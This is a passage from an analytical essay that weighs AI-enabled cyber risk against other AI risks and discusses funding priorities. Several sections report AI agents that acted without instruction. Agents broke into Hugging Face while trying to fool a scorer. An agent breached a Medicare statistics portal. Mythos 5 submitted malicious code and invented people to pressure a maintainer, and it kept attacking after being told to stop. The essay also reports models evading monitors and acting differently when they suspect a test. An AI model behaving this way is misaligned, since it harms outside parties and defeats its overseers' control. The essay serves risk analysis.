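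The mildest version of the blackout would still cost about 24 times as much as NotPetya. Published warnings about water are vaguer. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion piece by Franklin Kramer and two co-authors, compares a broad attack to a public health crisis affecting the whole population. The Congressional Research Service notes that water systems generally aren't connected to each other, so a failure stays in one community, although that community can contain millions of people. The transmission grid connects local power networks, so an attack on it could affect several states. The grid also has compulsory security standards, which water systems lack.

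### What could make many services fail together

A national disaster in water would need many separate failures at about the same time. Suppose 100 utilities each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 utilities instead depend on the same component, and an attacker has a 1% chance of disabling it everywhere, the average is still one failure a year, but the chance that all 100 fail together is 1%.

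Simultaneous failures are also worse than the same number spread over time. Neighbouring towns can normally lend each other workers, pumps and bottled water, but not when they all have the same emergency. A manufacturer that keeps only a few spare controllers in stock can't quickly replace hundreds.

Essential services have weaknesses in common. The same few manufacturers supply controllers to utilities across the country, and one contractor may use the same password for many customers. The flaws Forescout found in November are in software that many kinds of device use. A war can also lead one attacker to strike everywhere at once, which is roughly what seems to have happened in July.

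These weaknesses have rarely led to disasters, partly because attackers have to learn how each plant works. Two towns may own the same controller and use it for different things, so a change that floods one may do nothing in the other. AI could do much of that learning for hundreds of plants in parallel, and I think this is the most plausible way for it to make the worst case worse. This is a guess about something that hasn't happened yet, and the Frenos results support only the part about planning.

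Many potential attackers have reasons not to cause a major blackout. Most criminals want to be paid, and a blackout across several states would bring them much more attention than money. The governments most able to cause one could probably have tried without AI, but they have held back because they fear retaliation or are saving their access for a war. AI would therefore increase the risk of a worst-case attack most by helping groups that want mass disruption but have lacked the skill to cause it, such as the hacktivists who claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attacks.

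Past losses can't show how likely the $243 billion blackout is. If it had a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be about $1.2 billion a year. If AI raised the chance to 1 in 50, the expected loss would be nearly $4.9 billion a year. Both probabilities are invented, and it would take a very long time to find out which was closer, because the chance of going ten years without such a blackout would be 95% at the lower probability and still 82% at the higher one.

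## Counting AI agents that attack without being told to

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government broke into outside computers, or tried to, although nobody had told them to attack those computers. Banks and water utilities usually think of their likely attackers as criminals, spies and hacktivists. An estimate of cyber risk based only on human attackers leaves out attacks by these agents.

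### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on the ExploitGym benchmark, where perhaps a third of the tasks cannot be solved using the assigned flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to message each other through a shared internal system, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work for METR, and the third is chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research.

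The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how they would be graded, rather than to get the answers, and they weren't after money. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the assigned flaw. They looked for ways to fool this scorer and hoped that private files on Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags.

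They also recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the agents then using the message board joined in anyway, and they reached private code and database records. Early on 12 July many of them stopped running at the same time, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

OpenAI had already had a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents knocked out the same internal system. OpenAI replaced the system, which wiped an earlier set of messages, and restarted its experiments on 7 July. The agents had a new message board within about two days.

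The count of agents is fairly reliable, because the investigators could trace messages back to the agents that sent them. Their account of the motive is less certain. They had six days and far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and about 5% of the agents involved were copies of that model. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the extent of the damage to Hugging Face.

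### A statistics portal and an open-source project

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency. Early on 19 June it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the prime minister said there was also no sign that it had reached personal information.

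OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of old agent runs, and emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. This case is the most important one for estimating risk because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything, even as an exercise.

In late July, Britain's AISI ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with internet access left on and, as usual, the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. In ten of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. A set-up mistake made some runs look impossible to complete within the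 rules, but agents also went out of scope in runs without it.

Mythos 5 described the maintainer as part of the exercise. To test whether it attacked because it believed this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation with increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued attacking in all of those replays. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

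Anthropic found four more cases in its own records. In each, testers had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, and the model got into somebody else's system. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other cases as severe.

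### What these cases add to the sum

Attacks that agents begin belong in the expected-loss sum as a separate type of attack. For this type, the number of attempts in a year is

$$N = R \times s$$

where R is the number of runs in which an agent can reach outside computers and s is the share of those runs in which it attacks one unbidden. R is growing with every new use of agents. The evidence on s is very poor. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's first scan of its own tests found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, which is roughly two in 100,000.

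A million runs a year would produce about 20 attacks at the lower rate and about 210,000 at the higher one. Neither rate describes ordinary use. The higher one comes from very hard hacking tasks without safeguards, and the runs weren't independent because some of those agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. The lower one includes many runs in which the model may never have reached the internet.

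An AI agent that attacks without being told to has no criminal motive, so it may attack organisations that have nothing a thief could profitably sell. The threat of prison doesn't deter it either. But each successful attack does less harm than a criminal's, since nobody demands a ransom or empties an account afterwards. The harm from the known cases is tiny compared with the yearly cost of ordinary cybercrime. These cases matter mostly as evidence about what more capable agents might do.

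Many copies acting at once can raise the chance of success a great deal. If each of n agents independently has a chance p of finding a way in, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each agent's chance of success, p, were 0.5% (an invented figure), one agent would almost always fail, but at least one of 700 would succeed 97% of the time. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, so the real figure would be lower. However, if agents share their discoveries, only one of them needs to get in. At Hugging Face, a single agent found working login details, and hundreds of others built on its later discoveries.

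Developers can in principle stop these attacks by shutting off the model, which nobody can do with a foreign spy agency. Open-weight models are an exception, because their developers can't shut off copies that other people run. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of a security alert, but the behaviour had been going on for three days by then. Anthropic didn't discover one of its incidents, from January, until August. Better monitoring would help, but Järviniemi and colleagues note that Mythos 5 tended to produce bad arguments that its targets were simulated, and that a monitor reading such arguments may accept them.

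It is unclear whether newer models are safer. The same researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking tasks and counted how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
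| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, but the later ones also suspected far more often that they were being tested, and they may act differently when they don't suspect it. OpenAI's models got worse with each release. This trend is also hard to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It may or may not hold back more in a setting it believes is real.

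### How secure software could lower other AI risks

Chaver, of the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* that security work can reduce the danger from AI itself. Anyone who wants to steal a frontier model has to break into the computers that hold its parameters. An agent that has escaped its developer's control needs computers to run on, and it has to take them unless somebody provides them. Both depend on weak systems, so fixing those systems makes both harder.

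This protection doesn't require solving alignment, the problem of making a model reliably act as intended, so Chaver thinks it would matter most if dangerous models arrive before a solution does. People have also tested security methods for decades, and most of these methods would still work if a different kind of AI replaced today's language models.

The simulated tasks give this argument some support. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back from an attack, it was usually because of a practical obstacle, judging by their written reasoning, and less often because the attack was harmful or out of scope. Models like these will attack less if attacking is harder. For the other five models, concerns about harm or scope, or suspicion of a test, mattered more, so better security would make less difference.

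The Medicare case is less encouraging because the agent failed at one agency and then succeeded at another. The first agency's defences protected only its own data. If agents move on to easier targets, security at the best-defended organisations does little to reduce the total number of successful attacks, and security at the worst-defended ones matters more.

### Would security hold against a much more capable AI?

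Chaver mentions, but doesn't develop, the objection that a truly superintelligent AI would get past any protection, so people should work only on alignment. This objection has some merit. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network every time it tried. An AI that couldn't find a flaw in the software could still deceive the people who run it, as Mythos 5 tried to do. A developer that lets agents write its code and manage its computers has given them much of the access that an outsider would need to steal.

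But the objection is about a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, and the agents of 2026 were not like that. One careful maintainer defeated the attack on the open-source project, and cancelling login details ended what remained of the Hugging Face break-in. Security can also be worth having even if it eventually fails. People have more chances to notice an agent that needs three weeks instead of three hours, and each failed attempt is evidence that the model is unsafe to use.

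The value of this depends on how long ordinary barriers can stop AI. If that lasts several years, security could prevent many incidents and give alignment researchers time and real cases to study, but if it lasts only a few months, most security projects will finish too late. One of the Hugging Face investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on security alone, but it does much less to justify neglecting security.

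### Could security give a few people too much power?

If one company or government had a far more capable model than anyone else, perfect security would protect that lead by preventing others from stealing the model. Those in charge could then use it against rivals or their own citizens. Chaver also lists the risk of a preemptive strike. A state that could neither copy a rival's model nor see how advanced it was might attack before the rival's advantage became overwhelming.

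Theft is a poor remedy for concentrated power, though, because the most likely thieves are intelligence services and organised criminals, who would gain power when the public would not. Weak security doesn't prevent concentration either. The June 2026 directive led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, at a time when nobody claimed that frontier models were safe from theft.

Some security work even limits the people in charge. Chaver's shortlist covers the integrity of models, which means that nobody can secretly alter them, as well as their secrecy. A control that stops a foreign spy from giving a model a hidden loyalty should also stop a chief executive from doing so, if the executive can't switch it off. Ensuring that requires outside inspectors or a law, which security engineers can't supply. The objection is strong against locking up models without such oversight, but it doesn't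 apply to repairing a hospital's software, which gives nobody power over anyone.

### Work that serves both purposes

Chaver expects much of the work to help against spies, terrorists and rogue AI alike. Some of it also reduces ordinary cyber losses, but not all of it does:

| Work | Reduces ordinary cyber losses | Reduces the risk from stolen models and uncontrolled agents |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing widely used software and removing exposed passwords | Yes | Yes |
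| Checking code from strangers before accepting it | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting model parameters from theft | Only if criminals would get the stolen model | Yes |
| Confining and monitoring a developer's own agents | Only the attacks those agents begin | Yes |
| Checking the identity of customers who want hacking abilities | Yes | Hardly |
| Verifying what large data centres are computing | No | Yes |
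| Backups and manual operation at a water utility | Yes | Limits the damage, but doesn't stop theft or escape |

The first two rows give the strongest reason to treat software security and AI safety as one problem. The login details that the agents used against Hugging Face were exposed on the internet, where a criminal could also have found them. AI developers' computers also run widely used software, so a fix to the Linux kernel may protect both a town's website and a frontier model.

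Checking customers' identities does much less to stop out-of-control agents, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face and Medicare were already inside OpenAI and never had to apply for an account. Confining agents could have prevented both break-ins, but it doesn't protect a small firm from a ransomware gang that uses a free model.

A water utility that can run its pumps by hand protects its customers from cyberattacks by a rogue AI agent as well as by Iran, but this does nothing to prevent the theft of a frontier model. Someone who cares mainly about loss of control should therefore start by securing AI developers' computers and the software they run on, while someone more concerned about water should start with the utility.

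## Ranking cyber risk against other AI risks

Most spending forces a choice between cyber risk and other AI risks. A government that hires fifty security engineers for its water utilities could have hired fifty people to watch for new diseases, so it needs some idea of which danger is greater. In a 2025 survey, AI experts ranked cyberattacks near the top, but in a single category with biological weapons. Some spending may reduce several risks at once. For example, a repair to the Linux kernel may protect both a hospital and a frontier model.

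### What 272 experts predicted

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. The MIT-led team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

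For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years ending in late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy around the world. Experts did this once assuming that nobody would add new protections against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective measures.

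These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | 95% interval | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

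"Competitive dynamics" means that companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from a criminal, an accident or the AI system itself.

All five intervals include 17.5%, so the order in the table isn't settled. Weapons and cyberattacks could belong at the top or below competitive dynamics. The average severity scores don't help rank the risks, because three of the five tied at 3.49 out of 5. The intervals also reflect only the variation expected from surveying different experts, so they don't account for a mistake that all the experts share.

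The team also asked everyone to name the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, ahead of concentration of power at 23.5%. If the choices had been spread evenly, each risk would have received 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks are therefore a common worry, though nearly three quarters of the experts left them out of their top three.

Among industries, experts rated national security as extremely vulnerable to weapons and cyberattacks. They thought that AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, but that governments and the developers of general-purpose models were the most responsible for reducing them. This division of responsibility doesn't fit the summer's attacks on water systems well, because the attackers used default passwords that only a utility or its contractor could change.

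### Why 21% is not the chance of a cyber catastrophe

It is impossible to work out a figure for cyberattacks alone from the experts' answers, because the weapons category combines malware with autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An expert who expected an engineered pandemic and no serious cyberattack could have given the same answer as one who expected the reverse. Some cyber risk also falls outside the weapons category. "Dangerous capabilities" includes cyber-offence, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists another category for attacks on AI systems and the software used to build them.

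The definition of catastrophe makes this worse, because it treats $100 billion in damage and a million deaths as equally harmful. A cyberattack could plausibly cost $100 billion and kill hardly anyone. It is also unclear whether experts were thinking of one disaster or the total losses over five years. If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year and AI adds 5% to that, the extra losses reach $125 billion in five years without any single event that people would call a catastrophe.

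Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold for "catastrophic" at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, since the level below catastrophic still stops at $10 billion. NotPetya, which caused just over $10 billion in damage, falls into this gap.

Experts on AI risk may also be too pessimistic. Some of them volunteered for the survey, and each rated only the risks in their own field, where they may be especially worried. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasters in tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so most of the difference from the survey's estimates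 could come from the definition.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 85\%$$

Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks overlap and one disaster could count under several headings. They are right, but the overlap also means that readers shouldn't treat the 24 figures as separate forecasts.

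The last round ended about five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The same experts would probably rate cyberattacks higher today. But the Hugging Face break-in was also evidence about loss of control, so they might raise their rating of that risk by as much or more, and the ranking could stay the same.

### How the value of a life changes the order

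Treating $100 billion as equal to a million deaths values each life at $100,000, while American regulators use figures closer to $10 million. The survey's thresholds were never meant to put a price on life, and the team accepts that they may not be equivalent, but a hypothetical example shows how much the ranking depends on them.

Suppose that over five years there is a 1% chance of a pandemic that kills 5 million people, and a 20% chance of a cyberattack that costs $150 billion and kills nobody. The expected losses are 50,000 lives and $30 billion. The two risks are equally bad if a life is worth

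$$\frac{\$30\ \text{billion}}{50{,}000} = \$600{,}000$$

The cyberattack's expected harm is six times the pandemic's if a life is valued at $100,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, the pandemic's expected harm is about 17 times the cyberattack's, even though the pandemic is 20 times less likely.

If AI also adds $50 billion a year to the cost of ordinary cybercrime, the expected cyber loss rises to $280 billion and the break-even value to $5.6 million a life. At $10 million a life, the expected loss from the pandemic is then less than twice the cyber loss. The example leaves out the enormous economic cost of a pandemic and any deaths from cyberattacks. Still, someone who ranks cyber risk by its worst disaster alone will probably rank it too low, because much of the damage comes from attacks too small to make the news.

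### Cyberattacks beside three other dangers

Cyber risk differs from biological misuse, loss of control and concentration of power in the size of the expected loss and in other ways. The entries below are judgements, and those for loss of control are the least certain.

| | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Certain on a small scale | Low, but hard to estimate | Small incidents in 2026 | Likely to some degree |
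| Worst case | Long failures of power or payments | Millions of deaths or more | People permanently lose control | A few people rule without limits |
| Reversibility | Usually good | Poor | Possibly none | Poor |
| Warning time | Many smaller attacks first | Perhaps none | Some, unless models hide it | Years, but easy to dispute |
| Measuring progress | Fairly easy | Hard | Hard | Very hard |

The clearest argument for ranking cyber risk first is its likelihood, because AI-assisted attacks already happen every week. The experts surveyed put the chance that AI pursuing its own goals will cause a catastrophe at about 17% if nobody adds protections, and 9% if people take practical measures. The survey has no separate figure for biological misuse. The experts disagreed more about misaligned AI and concentration of power than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime.

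The worst case for cyber risk looks less severe than the worst cases for the other AI risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities in its models, warns that spreading the ability to make a new, highly contagious pathogen could cause millions of deaths. The most severe published blackout scenario would cost more than $1 trillion, but most people would survive it. A cyberattack that started a war or disabled hospitals across a continent could kill far more people, but much more would have to go wrong.

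The biggest difference between cyber and biological risk is how easily the damage can be reversed. A computer worm and a biological virus both spread by themselves, but engineers can disconnect an infected machine, restore it from a backup and install a patch. Deaths from a virus are permanent, and a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a patch. Some cyber losses are permanent too. A hospital can't undo the theft of patient records by rebuilding its servers.

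Cyber risk also comes with more warning, because small attacks usually come before large ones and defenders can learn from each. With biological weapons, the first sign of a successful attack could be the outbreak itself. Loss of control has produced some warnings, but later ones may be harder to see. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes get past the company's monitors when testers told it to try. Concentration of power may take years, and its beneficiaries can defend each step as ordinary business or politics.

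Testers can measure hacking skill directly by letting a model attack a copy of a real program. For biological risk, they can't release a pathogen to find out whether it works, so they judge from tests of knowledge and laboratory skills. Alignment tests can be misleading because a model may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. For concentration of power, people haven't agreed on what to measure. Good measurement makes it easier to check what spending on cyber risk achieves, but a funder may also mistake the risk with the best data for the most important one.

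### How two developers set their thresholds

AI developers have to rank risks too, because they decide which abilities should delay a model. OpenAI tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and the "Critical" threshold if it creates a new kind of danger.

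| Area | What makes a model High | What a High rating requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | It helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Strong security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity | It automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws by itself | The same, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour when OpenAI uses it widely in-house |
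| AI self-improvement | It helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | Strong security controls |

A model is Critical if it can help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can fully automate AI research. In each case, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

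On paper, OpenAI treats cyber risk as seriously as biological risk, and in one respect more seriously. Cybersecurity is the only area in which a High rating by itself requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI's reason is that a model able to act alone for long periods and break out of its test environment could also stop the company from detecting other dangers. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* highlights this requirement in a critique of the thresholds.

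The Critical rating delayed GPT-6 Astra by weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company decided on 7 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

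Some of the delay had a different cause. OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August. The lasting need for extra computing may matter more than the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

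The release shows how much discretion the word "halt" leaves OpenAI. OpenAI writes the safeguards, tests them and decides whether they are good enough, so a Critical rating stops a model only for as long as OpenAI thinks it should. The company began rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). At the end of September, it was still working on rules for the safety evidence it wants before each large training run, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

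Anthropic ranks the risks differently. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has no row for cyberattacks, although the company had restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill three months earlier. The policy covers these four dangers instead:

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training who want known chemical or biological weapons | Block dangerous requests, vet users who need exceptions, and guard the model against theft |
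| Help for well-funded teams that want new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detecting the likeliest threats |
| Misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems | Publish reports on what its models can do, how they behave and how it monitors them |
| AI that automates research | Attempt unusually ambitious security projects, record all important development work and get an outside review |

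These plans are also weaker than a promise to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers pause, the least careful ones will set the pace.

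The two companies' definitions explain part of the disagreement about cyber risk. OpenAI tracks abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A cyberattack could reach the financial threshold without killing anyone. Anthropic's policy is about the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or global stability, which a cyberattack is much less likely to cause. Anthropic handles hacking through other rules, such as its limits on access to Mythos, so the absence of a cyber row doesn't mean it considers hacking unimportant.

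OpenAI's definition also gives lives a much higher weight relative to money than the expert survey does. It equates thousands of casualties with hundreds of billions of dollars, or roughly $100 million per person, which is a thousand times the survey's ratio. An engineered disease that killed 50,000 people would count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but its death toll alone would be far below the survey's threshold for a catastrophe.

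Neither company's list matches the experts' top five. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can measure the ability behind it and the harm would be immediate or irreparable. Hacking and pathogens fit those conditions much better than a slow loss of trust or a gradual concentration of power. When the current framework came out, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Anthropic addresses concentration of power indirectly, by recommending that once AI can automate research, developers should prevent even their own chief executives from getting around the rules on using it.

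### The case for ranking cyber risk first

One argument for putting cyber risk first is that it is already doing damage, while the case for acting on the other dangers depends largely on forecasts. Twenty organisations that recover from ransomware this month definitely benefit, whereas a programme against engineered pandemics may run for ten years and prevent nothing, because nobody would have attempted an attack.

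The damage that has already happened is a good reason to act on cyber risk now, but it doesn't show that cyber risk is larger than other AI risks. If governments counted only past damage, they wouldn't prepare for engineered pandemics until after one had occurred.

Chaver makes the better argument, that security work also reduces the danger from AI itself, because a developer with poor security can't reliably keep any of its other promises. For example, a group that steals a frontier model can remove its safeguards and ask it for help with a pathogen. Anthropic's policy supports this argument, because it calls for protection against theft in both of its rows on weapons and in its row on automated research.

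However, this argument applies mostly to AI developers' computers and the software they run, so someone persuaded by it needn't change their view of cyber risk in general. Stealing a model also matters less once an equally capable open-weight model is available to download.

Timing is another reason to put cyber risk first for now. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have an advantage that may be brief, and should use it before strong hacking abilities become widely available. OpenAI sells tools for this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the short lag between closed and open-weight models supports it. If the advantage lasts only months, a government could sensibly spend on software repairs this year and on pandemic defences next year, even if it considers pandemics the greater danger. But pandemic defences take years to build, so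 delaying them is also risky.

### The case for ranking it lower

Cyberattacks have killed very few people compared with diseases or wars. Even if the true death toll were a hundred times the confirmed one, it would be tiny beside the millions who died of COVID-19. For anyone who cares mainly about preventing mass death, biological misuse therefore ranks above cyber risk, unless they think a deadly biological attack is extremely unlikely.

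Victims also usually recover. Minnesota's towns had their water systems back within days, and companies that lost hundreds of millions of dollars to NotPetya are still in business. But recovery depends on outside help, which would run short if many victims needed it at once. The damage from cyberattacks has been recoverable at the scale seen so far, and nobody knows how large an attack would have to be before that changed.

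A further argument for giving cyber risk lower priority is that banks and software companies already pay for their own defence, whereas nobody makes much money from preventing the loss of control over AI. This is a reason to be careful about where extra money goes, but it doesn't make the risk smaller. Buyers of security also pay only for protection that benefits them, so a bank won't pay to secure a town's water or to stop terrorists from using a stolen AI model.

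The survey offers limited guidance on what to fund, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts which measures would work or what they would cost. The experts expected practical measures to cut the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 9 percentage points, and from misaligned AI by 8, but each expert may have imagined different measures. A 9-point reduction that costs $500 billion could be a worse use of money than an 8-point reduction that costs $5 billion.

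Cyber risk could also draw attention away from dangers that are harder to see. There is at most weak evidence of this in OpenAI publishing its detailed proposals on cyber defence while its proposals for slowing AI development were still to come. Its decision to stop treating manipulation as a critical risk is no stronger evidence, because it came ten months before the company released a model that it rated High for cybersecurity. The Hugging Face break-in had the opposite effect. OpenAI responded by demanding stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, which meant more work on preventing loss of control.

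## Deciding where more money and people do most good

A funder can't decide where to put the next million dollars just by ranking risks by size, because a smaller risk may be much cheaper to reduce.

### When the smaller risk comes first

All the figures in this example are invented. Risk A is a wave of ordinary attacks, with a 50% chance each year of causing a $5 billion loss. Risk B is a catastrophe, with a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $5 trillion loss. The expected loss is $2.5 billion a year from A and $5 billion a year from B, so B is the larger risk.

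Now suppose the same budget could cut A's expected loss by 40% or B's by 5%. Spending it on A would save $1 billion a year, compared with $250 million for B, so it would do four times as much good on A, even though A is the smaller risk.

The yearly saving from a budget is roughly

$$p \times L \times r \times (1-w)$$

where p is the chance of the loss, L its size, r the share of the expected loss that the budget removes, and w the chance that somebody else would have paid for the same work anyway. The example sets w at zero. Any one of these changes would make B the better choice:

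| Change to the example | Saved on A | Saved on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $250 million |
| The budget cuts B by 25% instead of 5% | $1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| B has a 0.5% yearly chance instead of 0.1% | $1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Other people have already spent three such budgets on A | $216 million | $250 million |
| Somebody else would pay for the work on A anyway, with 80% probability | $200 million | $250 million |

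The fourth row assumes that each budget removes 40% of the remaining loss. The first budget then saves $1 billion, the second $600 million, the third $360 million and the fourth $216 million. B is now the better place for the money, even though nothing about B has changed. This is why neglectedness matters so much when deciding where to spend a little extra.

A funder can learn something about r and w from earlier projects and from who else is paying. The chance of B is harder to estimate because, as with the blackout that Lloyd's imagined, ten years without a catastrophe would hardly show whether the yearly chance is 0.1% or 0.5%. Two careful people can therefore disagree about A and B without either making a mistake.

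A single measure can also reduce both risks. If a repair to widely used software cut A by 35% and B by 5%, it would save $1.125 billion, more than the best measure against A alone.

### What people already spend

The research firm Gartner forecast in 2025 that the world would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026. The forecast predates Mythos Preview, so actual spending may be higher. Most of this money comes from organisations protecting themselves. A charity that added $10 million would raise the total by less than 0.005%.

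Public money for organisations that can't protect themselves is much scarcer. A 2021 law gave American state and local governments $1 billion for cybersecurity over four years, or about $250 million a year. JPMorgan Chase alone told shareholders in 2019 that it was spending nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity.

Some of the American government's help has also shrunk. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, and President Trump's 2026 budget request proposed cutting nearly $500 million from the agency. At the end of September 2025, the federal government stopped funding a centre that warned state and local governments about attacks, and the centre began charging for membership. A town with two water operators can't replace such help with its own staff, as a large bank can.

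AI companies have promised money too. With Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered 25 times as much in model credits as in cash donations to open-source groups. The credits pay for searching for vulnerabilities, but the work that has piled up since then is mostly fixing them, which takes people's time. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced $25 billion for health and resilience to AI, without dividing the sum between them. Even a small part of that would be large compared with the federal grants to states.

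Philanthropists who worry about AI may have more money than they can spend well. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of them hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people are available to find and vet projects. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025) adds that funders don't receive promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. Both are recruiting posts from Coefficient Giving, which therefore has a reason to stress the shortage. Still, their claims are somewhat more credible because funders would normally be reluctant to admit that they have trouble spending money.

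The field is also small. Dickens's *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps* identified 77 organisations across 34 areas of work, or just over two per area. In a field this small, one competent new group can make a visible difference, and a shortage of founders can delay a lot of funding.

### Who works on what

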